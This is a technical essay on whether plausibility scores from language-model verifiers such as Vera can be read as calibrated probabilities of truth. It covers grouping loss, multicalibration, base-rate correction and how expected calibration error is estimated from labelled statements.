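# Calibration of verifier scores as plausibility estimates for declarative statements

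## Plausibility scores and what it means for them to be calibrated

A verifier is a model that takes a declarative statement and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how plausible or correct the statement is. Developers use verifiers to catch errors in text that language models write, to filter generated facts before another model uses them, and to choose among candidate answers. In some of these uses only the order of the scores matters, but in others people want to read a score of 0.7 as a 70 per cent chance that the statement is true. That reading is legitimate only if the scores are calibrated.

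Vera, a verifier for commonsense statements that Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *VERA* (2023), gave 0.70 to the statement that a three-dimensional cube has six faces and 0.46 to the same statement with eight faces. A cube always has six faces, so if 0.70 is a probability, it is how often the statements Vera scores at 0.70 are true, not how often cubes have six faces.

### From statement to score

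Liu and colleagues set five conditions on the input. It must be in natural language, declarative and self-contained, with an objective label of correct or incorrect that people could in principle determine using widely held commonsense knowledge. The commonsense condition is specific to Vera and excludes encyclopedic facts such as the capital of Slovenia. The other four give a general definition of a statement as a self-contained declarative sentence that someone can label true or false.

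These conditions matter because calibration compares scores with labels, so it can't be measured on a sentence without a settled label. *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (Eichel and Schulte im Walde, 2024) points out that even "a human breathes" does not hold if the human is dead, so even this sentence can lack a settled label. Contested claims and underspecified propositions are harder still to label, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a classifier with only two labels puts them under true or false anyway. Vera also returns a score for any input, inside its scope or not, so a user cannot tell from the score whether the input met the conditions.

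Vera itself is a language model with one extra layer. The language model turns the statement into a vector, and the extra layer turns the vector into a single unbounded number z, the logit. The sigmoid function then squeezes the logit into the plausibility score s:

s = σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Solving for z gives z = ln(s / (1 − s)), so the logit is the log-odds of the score. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of −2 gives about 0.12. When Liu and colleagues need a yes-or-no answer, they use a score threshold of 0.5, which is equivalent to checking whether the logit is positive.

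The sigmoid guarantees only that the score lies between 0 and 1. It maps any real number to that range, including numbers that have nothing to do with plausibility.

### Calibration

Draw a statement at random from some population. Let Y be its label, 1 for true and 0 for false, and let S be its score. The verifier is calibrated on that population if, for every score s that it gives out,

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s

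If a verifier's scores are calibrated, 70 per cent of the statements it scores 0.7 are true, as are 10 per cent of those it scores 0.1. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), states the same condition for two-class classifiers in general and traces the idea to weather forecasting. It reproduces a table from 1920 in which 15 forecasts put the chance of rain between 40 and 49 per cent. Rain followed 8 of them, or 53 per cent, so those forecasts were a little low. Gupta and Ramdas (2021) point out in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* that one day's weather cannot show whether 0.7 was the right chance of rain for that day. We can only check whether it rained on about 70 per cent of the days that got a 0.7.

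A verifier is overconfident at a given score if the statements with that score are true less often than the score implies, for example if only 80 per cent of the statements scored 0.9 are true. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021) uses the same example for classifiers.

The definition also ties calibration to a population, so describing a model as "well calibrated" is incomplete without naming the population. Every population has a base rate, the share of its statements that are true. Suppose a verifier is calibrated on a population where half the statements are true, and is then used on one where only a tenth are. If the distribution of scores stays the same among true statements and among false ones, a score of 0.7 from the same verifier now corresponds to a probability of about 0.21.

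### Confidence calibration

Much of the machine-learning literature uses "calibration" to mean a weaker condition, confidence calibration, which requires that a share c of all predictions with confidence c be correct. Confidence is the probability assigned to the favoured label, which for a verifier is the larger of s and 1 − s. A statement with a score of 0.2 is therefore labelled "false" with confidence 0.8. Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026), in *Hierarchies of Calibration*, credit the notion to a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues, who gave it the misleading name "perfect calibration". Liu and colleagues describe the ideal for Vera in similar language, as a match between the model's confidence in its predictions and how often they are correct.

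A verifier can have perfect confidence calibration even when its scores are poor estimates of the chance that a statement is true. Suppose it scores 100 statements at 0.8 and another 100 at 0.2, and that all of the high group and 40 of the low group are true. Its confidence in its predicted label is 0.8 for every statement. That label is right for 100 statements in the high group and 60 in the low group, which makes 160 out of 200, or exactly 0.8. Confidence calibration holds because underconfidence in the high group cancels overconfidence in the low group. But a reader who takes the scores as chances of truth would put the low group at 0.2 when 40% of its statements are true, and the high group at 0.8 when all of its statements are true.

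Silva Filho and colleagues list the two notions as equivalent when there are only two classes. The example contradicts this, and Resin and colleagues classify confidence calibration as strictly weaker than calibration even for binary outcomes. They also classify marginal calibration as strictly weaker. For a verifier, marginal calibration requires only that the average score equal the base rate.

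The cancellation also happens in real classifiers. Gupta and Ramdas tested a ten-class image classifier and looked at predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6. Average confidence was 0.545, and accuracy nearly matched it. But accuracy was about 0.2 when the classifier predicted one particular class and about 0.9 for another. They propose checking that confidence matches accuracy separately for each predicted label. With two labels, this requirement reduces to P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, so anyone testing a verifier can work directly with the score.

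### Discrimination

Discrimination is how well the scores rank true statements above false ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

Calibration and discrimination are separate properties, and three imaginary verifiers make this plain. Each scores the same 100 statements, of which 60 are true.

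| Verifier | Scores | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.6 for every statement | Yes | 0.50 |
| Sorted | 0.02 for each true statement, 0.01 for each false one | No | 1.00 |
| Two-level | 0.9 for 50 statements, 45 of them true; 0.3 for the other 50, 15 of them true | Yes | 0.81 |

The constant verifier gives every statement the base rate as its score, so it meets the definition of calibration but can't distinguish one statement from another. The sorted verifier scores every true statement above every false one, but the usual threshold of 0.5 would label them all false. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so any change that preserves the order, such as halving every logit, can change calibration without affecting AUROC.

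A real verifier can come close to the constant verifier. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) scored the same true and false statements in eight languages. In English, their own method reached an AUROC of 0.78, with an average gap of 0.16 between score and observed frequency of truth. In Hindi, the gap fell to 0.06, but the AUROC was only 0.58. Srey and colleagues accept that such weak discrimination makes the good calibration figure less valuable.

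Picking the best of five candidate answers requires only a ranking, but setting a cut-off based on the harm each kind of error does requires calibration. If accepting a false statement does four times the harm of rejecting a true one, the best policy is to accept statements that score above 0.8. In the table, this rule accepts the two-level verifier's upper group but rejects everything the sorted verifier got right.

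### Where scores come from

Vera's scores come from an output layer added to a pretrained language model. The whole model was fine-tuned on labelled statements to give high logits to true statements and low logits to false ones. The other common methods try to extract a score that is, in some sense, already present in a general language model.

P(True) is the simplest of these. The score is the probability that the model assigns to the answer "True" when given a statement and asked whether it is true. The model can also assign some probability to words other than "True" and "False", so a later variant divides the probability of "True" by the total for those two. Srey and colleagues object that the method depends on the model being able to express what it knows through one fixed kind of question, and that the result can change with the prompt and with post-training.

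A probe uses the model's internal activations instead of its answer. Researchers run labelled statements through the model, record the activations at some layer, and train a small classifier on them. According to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, existing probes mostly assume a single axis with truth at one end and falsehood at the other. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) instead uses three classes (true, false and neither), trains a probe at every layer, and fits a correction on data reserved for that step so that the outputs can serve as probabilities.

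It is also possible to turn the question round and compare text likelihoods. Rather than asking whether a claim is true, Srey and colleagues measure how probable the model finds the wording of the claim after a description of factual statements, and again after a description of non-factual ones. Write q₁ and q₀ for the two likelihoods and π for the base rate. Bayes' rule then suggests the score

s = σ( ln(q₁ / q₀) + ln(π / (1 − π)) )

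If a claim is three times as likely under the factual description as under the other description, and half of all claims are true, the score is 0.75. With a base rate of 0.2, the same evidence gives 0.43. Taking the ratio is intended to cancel the effects of word frequency and phrasing, which also influence a single raw likelihood. In theory, this score comes closest to a real probability of truth. It would equal that probability if the model's two distributions matched the actual distributions of true and false claims, but those are unknown. Srey and colleagues also adjust for length and average over paraphrased descriptions, and they present the result as an approximation.

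Finally, a user can prompt the model for its confidence, and the model outputs a number such as "90%" in its reply. This method, called verbalised confidence, requires no access to the model's internal probabilities, but the number is generated like any other text.

### What "plausible" can mean

So far the scores have been about truth. The word "plausible" is looser than that, and researchers use it in at least four ways.

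"Plausible" can mean "probably true." Vera's scale fits this reading, since Liu and colleagues define a score of 1.0 as complete confidence that a statement is correct and 0.0 as complete confidence that it is incorrect.

"Plausible" can also mean typical of the world, or merely not ruled out. In *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025), Lepori, Hu and colleagues class chilling a drink with ice as probable, with snow as improbable, with fire as impossible, and with yesterday as inconceivable. Only ice is typical, but snow is not ruled out. *Modeling Semantic Plausibility by Injecting World Knowledge* (2018) uses the permissive sense, counting a man swallowing a paintball as plausible because the object is small enough, however rarely it happens. Events that are typical of the world are not always common in text. Eichel and Schulte im Walde note that a text is much more likely to mention a human dying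 than a human breathing. This is one reason why, in *The Validity of Coreference-based Evaluations of Natural Language Understanding* (2026), odd but possible events such as a dentist breathing helium are the hard cases for models that learn from word patterns.

Even likelihood and possibility differ at the bottom of the scale. In *Shades of Zero* (2025), people could tell impossible events from inconceivable ones but rated the likelihood of both at essentially zero.

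The remaining sense of "plausible" is "acceptable to most people". Eichel and Schulte im Walde measure plausibility as the proportion of judgements that find an event plausible, and they explicitly distinguish it from truth. Plausibility ratings can differ from true-or-false labels, as Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) found in *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*. Their raters judged single answers to 250 benchmark questions on a five-step scale: impossible, technically possible, plausible, likely, very likely. ("Plausible" is below "likely" on this scale, so it is not obvious what probability it should stand for.) For 22.4 per cent of the questions, the top-rated answer was not the one in the benchmark's key. In one question, Ash retakes a failed test and succeeds. Raters gave "proud" an average of 4.8 out of 5 as a description of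 how Ash will feel, but the key has a different answer. Liu and colleagues make statements for Vera by joining a question to each of its answer choices and marking all but the keyed one incorrect, a method that would label "Ash will feel proud" as false.

The wording of a statement can change which sense of plausibility applies to it. "A man can swallow a paintball" is true, and a good verifier should score it near 1 even though the event almost never occurs. "A man swallowed a paintball" can't be labeled true or false until someone specifies which man and when.

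Liu and colleagues conclude that Vera is well calibrated and that its score can serve as an estimate of a statement's plausibility. The calibration equation treats the score s as the probability that the statement is true, and that is the reading tested here. It requires each statement to have a label of 0 or 1 that does not depend on who judges it. A verifier that fails this test might still indicate fairly well what is typical or what most people would accept, but checking that would require frequencies of events or counts of opinions instead of these labels.

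## What the mathematics guarantees about a single statement

Calibration describes all the statements that share a score, taken together, so it does not guarantee that any particular statement scored 0.7 has a 70 per cent chance of being true. In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) defines a finite set of predictions as calibrated if their sum equals the number of events that occur. Ten statements scored 0.7 meet this definition if exactly seven are true, whichever seven they are. A single statement meets it only if it is true and scored 1, or false and scored 0.

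Suppose a verifier gives a score of 0.7 to 200 statements. Half are about the physical world, such as what happens to a glass dropped on concrete, and 90 of those 100 are true. The other half are about social life, such as how people react to a gift, and 50 of those 100 are true. Overall, 140 of the 200 are true, so the score is calibrated. But it is 0.2 below the fraction of physical statements that are true and 0.2 above the fraction for social ones, so the verifier would be miscalibrated for anyone who used it on only one kind.

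The score still gives correct totals. If a user accepts all 200 statements and each false one costs £2, a score of 0.7 correctly implies 60 false statements and a loss of £120. Höltgen proves more generally that predicted and actual totals agree if the predictions are calibrated on every set of cases with the same stakes. If a false physical statement instead costs £2 and a false social one £6, the score implies 30 false statements of each kind and a loss of £240, but there are actually 10 false physical statements and 50 false social ones, and the loss is £320.

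### The reference class problem

A single statement belongs to many classes, and the fraction of true statements can differ between them. The physical statements are true at a rate of 0.9 overall, but the rate might be 0.97 for statements about solid objects and 0.83 for statements about liquids. The frequencies alone do not determine whether the probability that a particular statement about a liquid is true is 0.9, 0.83, or the rate for some other class it belongs to. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

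Many philosophers treat the reference class problem as an objection to frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it also arise for the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations. If so, treating a verifier's score as a degree of belief instead of a frequency does not avoid the problem.

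Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, applies the problem to calibration. Hu disputes the claim, common in work on algorithmic fairness, that a risk score "means the same thing" for people in different groups if it is calibrated within each group. In Hu's example, everyone has a risk score of 8, which is supposed to indicate an 80 per cent chance of some outcome. The scores are calibrated within each race and each age group, but not within each sex. Emily is white, 20 years old and female. The outcome rate is 0.8 among white people, 0.8 among 20-year-olds, 0.675 among women, and 0.7 among white 20-year-old women. Knowing that the score is calibrated by race and age doesn't tell us which rate to use for Emily.

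We also cannot demand calibration within every possible group, because only a perfect predictor could achieve it, as Hu points out. If a verifier scores some true statements at 0.7, those statements form a group in which every statement is true, so the score of 0.7 is miscalibrated there.

Using the narrowest class available does not solve the problem either. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, give the usual objection that if we count only people identical to Alice in every way, nobody is left to count. For statements, by contrast, the narrowest class contains the statement itself and nothing else, so its rate of truth is the label the user wanted the verifier to estimate. For "a cube has six faces", that rate is 1.

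The philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed stopping at a homogeneous class, meaning one where no further division would change the probability. Roth and Tolbert object that this condition covers all possible divisions, so nobody can verify it with finite data.

Höltgen doesn't think the problem needs solving. He treats a probability as the output of a prediction method, not a property of the event. A method consists of a choice of information and a rule for turning it into a number. Different methods can be calibrated on different sets, and we should choose one that is calibrated on the sets we care about. This seems right for verifiers at least, since a statement with a settled label is already true or false and has no intermediate probability of its own, such as 0.7, for a score to match.

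Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) note in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* that we can't measure individual probabilities but can measure how often an outcome occurs in a large class. If a model's average prediction for that class clearly differs from the measured frequency, the model is wrong.

### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score, the mean squared difference between score and label, gives a way to put a number on the error in the example of physical and social statements. Write S for the score, Y for the label, and C for the share of true statements among those with score S. For a calibrated verifier, C equals S. In general,

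E[(S − Y)²] = E[(S − C)²] + E[C(1 − C)]

This follows from squaring S − Y = (S − C) + (C − Y) and averaging over statements. The cross term averages to zero because the labels of statements with the same score average to C. The mean of (S − C)² is the calibration loss. The mean of (C − Y)² is the refinement loss, which is small when the verifier sorts statements into groups that are nearly all true or nearly all false.

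The three imaginary verifiers from the discussion of discrimination, which all score the same 100 statements, divide up as follows.

| Verifier | Calibration loss | Refinement loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (0.6 for everything) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sorted (0.02 if true, 0.01 if false) | 0.576 | 0 | 0.576 |
| Two-level (0.9 or 0.3) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Neither loss can be negative, so the calibration loss is never larger than the Brier score, and a Brier score near zero guarantees good calibration. A verifier with a higher score can also be well calibrated. The constant and two-level verifiers, for example, are perfectly calibrated and score 0.24 and 0.15. The Brier score alone also does not show how much better the probabilities could be. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) observe in *Beyond Calibration* that a classifier with a Brier score of 0.15 could have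 the best possible probabilities, if the outcomes are that unpredictable, or poor ones, if the outcomes are almost fully predictable.

To separate these cases, let Q be the true rate for a finer description of the statement, such as its kind. The refinement loss then splits again:

E[C(1 − C)] = E[(C − Q)²] + E[Q(1 − Q)]

The term E[(C − Q)²] is the grouping loss, the error left when statements with the same score have different true probabilities. The last term is the irreducible loss, which nobody can remove using that description alone.

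In the example, C is 0.7 for every statement, while Q is 0.9 for half of them and 0.5 for the rest. The refinement loss is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04, since C differs from Q by 0.2 for every statement. The irreducible loss is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5, which is 0.17. The calibration loss is zero.

These figures depend on how finely we describe the statements. This dependence is a measurable form of the reference class problem. Perez-Lebel and colleagues define Q using the whole input, which makes Q either 0 or 1 for a statement with a settled label. All 0.21 would then be grouping loss. The distinction between physical and social explains 0.04 of this, and a better set of distinctions would explain more.

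Good accuracy doesn't rule out grouping loss. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a classifier that is calibrated and makes the best possible yes-or-no decisions, even though every score differs from the true probability. The decisions are optimal as long as each score falls on the same side of 0.5 as the true probability.

### Measuring grouping loss

Nobody can observe Q, so Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss. They sort cases into bins by score and use a decision tree to divide each bin into regions where the labels seem to differ. The tree works on the network's internal activations, so they don't have to name the groups in advance. They fit the tree on half of the data, then measure the rate in each region on the other half. The more these rates differ within a bin, the larger the estimated loss. The estimate is a lower bound because cases can still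 differ within a region.

Sampling noise and binning both make the raw spread overstate the loss, so the method subtracts an estimate of each effect. Two groups of 30 statements, both with a true rate of 0.7, will rarely contain exactly 21 true statements each, and this alone produces an apparent grouping loss of 0.0035 on average. Binning adds to the spread because a bin from 0.6 to 0.7 mixes statements that the model scored differently. With 15 bins of equal width, it adds at most about 0.001 for a calibrated score, but it can add much more if the score is badly calibrated within bins.

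Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested 15 image classifiers on pictures unlike their training photographs, including paintings, toys and tattoos of familiar objects. One network, ConvNeXt Tiny, had a calibration loss of 0.017 and a grouping loss of at least 0.036. Recalibration, a correction fitted on labelled data that maps old scores to new ones, reduced the calibration loss to 0.000, but the grouping loss estimate was then 0.039. They found little or no grouping loss in any of the networks on ordinary photographs.

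Their language test is closer to what a verifier does. A version of BART received a question from a web forum and a hypothesis such as "This text is about Science & Mathematics", and returned its confidence that the hypothesis was true. There was no evidence of grouping loss on the five topics used in fine-tuning, but on five new topics the loss was at least 0.015, both before and after recalibration.

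Recalibration can't remove grouping loss because it uses only the score. The physical and social statements scored 0.7 all get the same new score. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that grouping loss stays the same if recalibration keeps different scores distinct and can rise if recalibration merges them.

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, then applied the method to language models that generate answers. They asked roughly 10,000 questions of each of three types: when a person was born, who founded a business, and who composed a piece of music. They obtained confidence scores both by having the model state a probability along with its answer and by using SelfCheckGPT, which measures how well repeated answers to the same question agree.

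For 5,000 questions about people's birth dates, the SelfCheckGPT scores for the model Mistral-7B looked close to calibrated overall. When Chen and colleagues grouped the people by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people but very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. Scores were also less reliable for obscure people than for famous ones.

The largest grouping losses were on the questions about composers. Chen and colleagues multiply their figures by 100 and appear to add up the squared errors for both labels, since some of their Brier scores exceed 100. Dividing by 200 puts the figures on the same scale as the 0.04 in the example:

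| Model and source of score | Original | Recalibrated | Recalibrated by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, stated probability | 0.048 | 0.046 | 0.004 |
| LLaMA-7B, stated probability | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.007 |
| LLaMA-7B, SelfCheckGPT | 0.023 | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| Mistral-7B, SelfCheckGPT | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.000 |

Ordinary recalibration barely changed the grouping loss in three cases and nearly doubled it in the other. For the last column, Chen and colleagues used a decision tree to divide the questions into eight groups and recalibrated each group separately. They use the same kind of tree to measure grouping loss, so we should expect some improvement on that measure. But the Brier score for Mistral-7B's stated probabilities also fell, from 0.171 with ordinary recalibration to 0.133 with the grouped version. This drop is nearly as large as the drop in grouping loss, so most of the gain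 is probably real. The grouped version had no advantage on open-ended questions that were not about particular entities.

Grouping loss can be small even when the scores are far off for some groups. The estimate for Mistral-7B's SelfCheckGPT scores on birth dates was only 0.001, despite the failures by nationality. The tree may have missed those groups, but averaging over all statements could also explain much of the low estimate. If one statement in a hundred belongs to a group whose true rate is 0.3 away from the score, that group adds only 0.0009 to the total.

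### Multicalibration

The direct way to protect such groups is to require calibration within each of them. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires that for every group G on a chosen list and every score s,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, statement in G) = s

The groups can overlap, so a single statement might be physical, about animals and a negation. If the list includes "physical" and "social", the verifier in the example fails. It would have to give the two kinds different scores to pass.

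Multicalibration avoids Hu's impossibility result by restricting the list of groups on which scores must be calibrated. Roth and Tolbert stress that it covers only groups that someone can identify with limited data and computation, which excludes groups such as "the true statements scored 0.7". Hu replies that an imperfect predictor will still be miscalibrated on some group outside the list, and a given case may belong to that group. Multicalibration may make the scores more accurate, but it doesn't establish which group is the right one for any individual case.

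Roth and Tolbert accept this for a single case but think the problem shrinks when a model makes many predictions. Suppose two verifiers are both calibrated on every listed group, but one gives a set of 1,000 statements an average score of 0.8 and the other gives the same set 0.5. We can treat those statements as another group and label them. If 560 are true, the first verifier is off by 0.24 and needs correcting. So two models can't remain equally well supported by the data while making very different predictions about a large share of cases, though they can still disagree about a few.

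Checking calibration requires labelled data, and simple sampling arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much. Checking a rate near 0.7 to within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 320 labels (1.96² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 0.05²). Ten score bins need about 3,200. Twenty separate kinds of statement, each with ten bins, need about 64,000, and even then around 10 of the 200 estimates will miss by more than 0.05 by chance. Overlapping groups need fewer labels, because one label counts towards every group that contains the statement. Rare groups need more. If a kind makes up 1 per cent of the population, a random sample needs 320,000 labels to include 3,200 of that kind. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, and checking all of them in ten bins each would take over three million labels.

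### Correcting for a new base rate

Often a user knows little about a new population except that true statements are rarer or more common in it. If that is the only relevant difference, an exact correction exists that needs far fewer labels.

Let π be the base rate. Bayes' rule gives the odds that a statement with score s is true:

P(Y = 1 | s) / P(Y = 0 | s) = [ p(s | Y = 1) / p(s | Y = 0) ] × [ π / (1 − π) ]

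The first bracket compares how common the score is among true statements with how common it is among false ones. Now assume that true statements have the same distribution of scores in the new population as in the old one, and that false statements do too. The first bracket then stays the same, and only the prior odds, π / (1 − π), change. Taking logarithms gives

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln(π_new / (1 − π_new)) − ln(π_old / (1 − π_old))

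If the score was calibrated on the old population, its logit equals the log-odds in that population, so the correction adds the same constant to every logit and leaves AUROC unchanged.

If a verifier is calibrated on a population where half the statements are true, a score of 0.80 corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 and a logit of 1.39. In a population where only 10 per cent are true, the prior odds drop from 1 to 1/9. This lowers the logit by 2.20 to −0.81, so the corrected score is about 0.31. A score of 0.90 becomes exactly 0.50, and 0.95 becomes 0.68.

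The user needs the new base rate, and the answer is quite sensitive to it. The same 0.80 becomes 0.17 if the new base rate is 5 per cent and 0.50 if it is 20 per cent. But the base rate is a single number, so a user can estimate it from a fairly small sample. With 200 randomly chosen labels, a user can estimate a rate of 10 per cent to within about 4 percentage points.

The harder condition to meet is that true and false statements each keep the same distribution of scores. This is plausible if someone only adds more false statements of the same sort to the pool, but much less plausible if the false statements come from a new source, such as a language model that writes convincing errors. Experiments that change the kind of statement test how scores behave in such cases.

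The two-level verifier shows how the correction can fail. It gave a score of 0.9 to 45 of the 60 true statements and to 5 of the 40 false ones. If the 40 false statements were replaced with more convincing ones, half of which scored 0.9, only 45 of the 65 statements scoring 0.9 would be true, or 69 per cent. The correction would still leave the score at 0.9, because the base rate would still be 60 per cent.

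## How calibration error is estimated from labelled statements

The imaginary verifiers in the earlier examples came with known rates of truth. For a real verifier we have only a sample of statements, each with a score and a label, and we have to estimate the rates from the labels. The usual target is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between a score and the rate of truth at that score:

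ECE = E[ |P(Y = 1 | S) − S| ]

### Bins and the reliability diagram

Suppose a verifier gives eight different scores to 200 statements, of which 122 are true.

| Score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| True | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 13 | 38 | 40 |

Real scores rarely repeat like this, so the standard method sorts statements into bins of similar scores and compares the average score in each bin with the share of its statements that are true. With five bins of equal width:

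| Bin | Statements | Average score | Share true | Gap | Gap × share of all statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.525 | 0.175 | 0.035 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |

A reliability diagram plots the share of statements that are true against the average score, with one point or bar per bin. If the scores are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here four points lie below it, which means the scores in those bins are too high, and the last is exactly on it. The binned ECE is the sum of the final column, 0.07.

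Bins can have equal counts instead of equal widths, as *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) explains. Five bins of 40 statements would put scores 0.10 and 0.30 in one bin, 0.45 and 0.65 in another, and 0.75 and 0.85 in a third, with 0.90 and 0.95 each in their own bin. The binned ECE would then be 0.11.

Many accounts of ECE, including the introductory *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), measure confidence calibration instead. Statements scored 0.10 then share a bin with those scored 0.90, because both have a confidence of 0.90. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that half the range is empty, since confidence cannot be below 0.5. With the same equal-width bins, confidence calibration gives a third figure, 0.04, because underconfidence about false statements offsets overconfidence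 about true ones.

So the same 200 labels give 0.04, 0.07 or 0.11, and all three would normally appear in a paper as "ECE".

### How noise makes a perfect verifier look miscalibrated

Take a perfectly calibrated verifier and a bin of n statements, all scored p. The number of true statements follows a binomial distribution, so the share true has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). It is as likely to land above p as below, roughly speaking, but the ECE takes the absolute value of the gap, so the two directions don't cancel out between bins. A normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation σ has an average absolute value of σ√(2/π), or about 0.8σ. The expected gap is therefore

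0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Even a perfectly calibrated verifier usually has a nonzero binned expected calibration error (ECE), because the fraction of true statements in each bin varies by chance. For a bin of n statements with scores near 0.5, the expected absolute gap between the mean score and the fraction of true statements is about 0.8 × √(0.25/n), or 0.09 when n is 20. If every bin is like this, the binned ECE also averages 0.09. Reducing this noise floor to 0.01 would take about 1,600 statements per bin.

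The floor on measured calibration error is lower for true rates near 0 or 1, where labels vary less. With 20 statements in a bin, the exact binomial calculation gives a floor of 0.088 at a true rate of 0.5, 0.051 at 0.9 and 0.027 at 0.98. The normal approximation is unreliable when a bin is expected to contain fewer than about five true or five false statements. A verifier that gives scores mostly near 0 or 1 can therefore get a lower ECE than a more cautious one, even if both are perfectly calibrated.

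*Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) derives this floor and shows how much of a reported ECE it can explain. In a test on 1,000 simulated cases, raising the number of bins from 5 to 50 raised the observed ECE from 0.025 to 0.059 and the floor from 0.019 to 0.056, so nearly all of the apparent miscalibration was noise.

Subtracting the floor from the observed ECE overcorrects. *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond* (2022) gives the expected observed gap when the true gap is not zero. With 20 statements and a true rate near 0.5, a true gap of 0.05 produces an observed gap of 0.10 on average, and subtracting the floor of 0.09 would leave only 0.01. A true gap of 0.20 produces an average observed gap of 0.20, so almost nothing should be subtracted.

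It is safer to use the floor as a benchmark. A perfectly calibrated verifier that gave the eight scores in the table to the same numbers of statements would have an average binned ECE of about 0.045, with a standard deviation of about 0.016, with either set of score bins. The observed 0.11 is far outside that range, but someone who had tried only equal-width bins would have seen 0.07, which they could reasonably have attributed to chance.

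### How bins hide real errors

The equal-width figure is lower because opposite errors cancel in the top bin, which holds 100 statements. Only 65 per cent of the statements scored 0.85 are true, which is four fewer true statements than their scores imply. Those scored 0.90 and 0.95 together include four more true statements than their scores imply, so the bin's measured calibration error is zero.

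More data does not fix this fault, since the errors would still cancel in an infinite sample. Narrower bins help, but they raise the noise floor. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, works through the trade-off for forecasts of continuous quantities. In the example, the error swings between positive and negative 50 times across the range and has a true size of 0.127. With 50 bins, each bin covers one full swing, so the error cancels out. With 303 bins, the most that 5,000 cases can support at the chosen error rate, about 0.12 of the 0.127 is visible.

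That calculation doesn't carry over directly to true-or-false labels, and nobody knows beforehand how sharply a verifier's errors vary with its score. One rule, which *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses for language models, is to keep adding bins as long as the share of true statements rises from each bin to the next. This at least stops analysts from choosing the number of bins that makes their model look best calibrated.

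### The impossibility result and the ranking approach

No estimator can remove the problem altogether. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states a precise version of a known impossibility result for the squared ECE, which is the average of the squared gap. If a model's scores can take any value in some interval around c, then for any estimator and any sample size, there is some population on which the estimator's average differs from the true squared ECE by at least c(1 − c)/2, which is 0.125 at c = 0.5.

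Two populations with very different calibration errors can produce the same kind of data. In both, all scores are very close to 0.5. In the first, half of the statements at each exact score are true. In the second, statements with the same exact score all have the same label. For example, every statement scored 0.5001 is true and every statement scored 0.5002 is false, and true and false labels are evenly mixed across the scores. If no score occurs twice in the sample, the data don't show which population they came from. But the squared ECE is about 0 in the first and 0.25 in the second, so an estimator that gives the same answer for both must be wrong by at least about 0.125 on one of them.

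The second population can be realistic for verifiers. Each statement's label is fixed, and a verifier with finely graded scores may never give two statements the same score. If it never does, the rate of truth at each score is either 0 or 1. Every estimate of calibration error for such a verifier therefore relies on the assumption that statements with nearly equal scores can share a rate.

Chatterjee and Barber's own measure, rankECE, uses that assumption directly. It sorts the statements by score, subtracts each score from its label, multiplies each difference by the next one in the list, and divides the sum of these products by the number of statements. For two neighbouring statements that both score about 0.7, the product is about 0.09 if both are true, −0.21 if only one is, and 0.49 if neither is. These products average zero if 70 per cent of such statements are true, but 0.04 if only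 50 per cent are, which is the square of the 0.2 gap between the score and the share of true statements.

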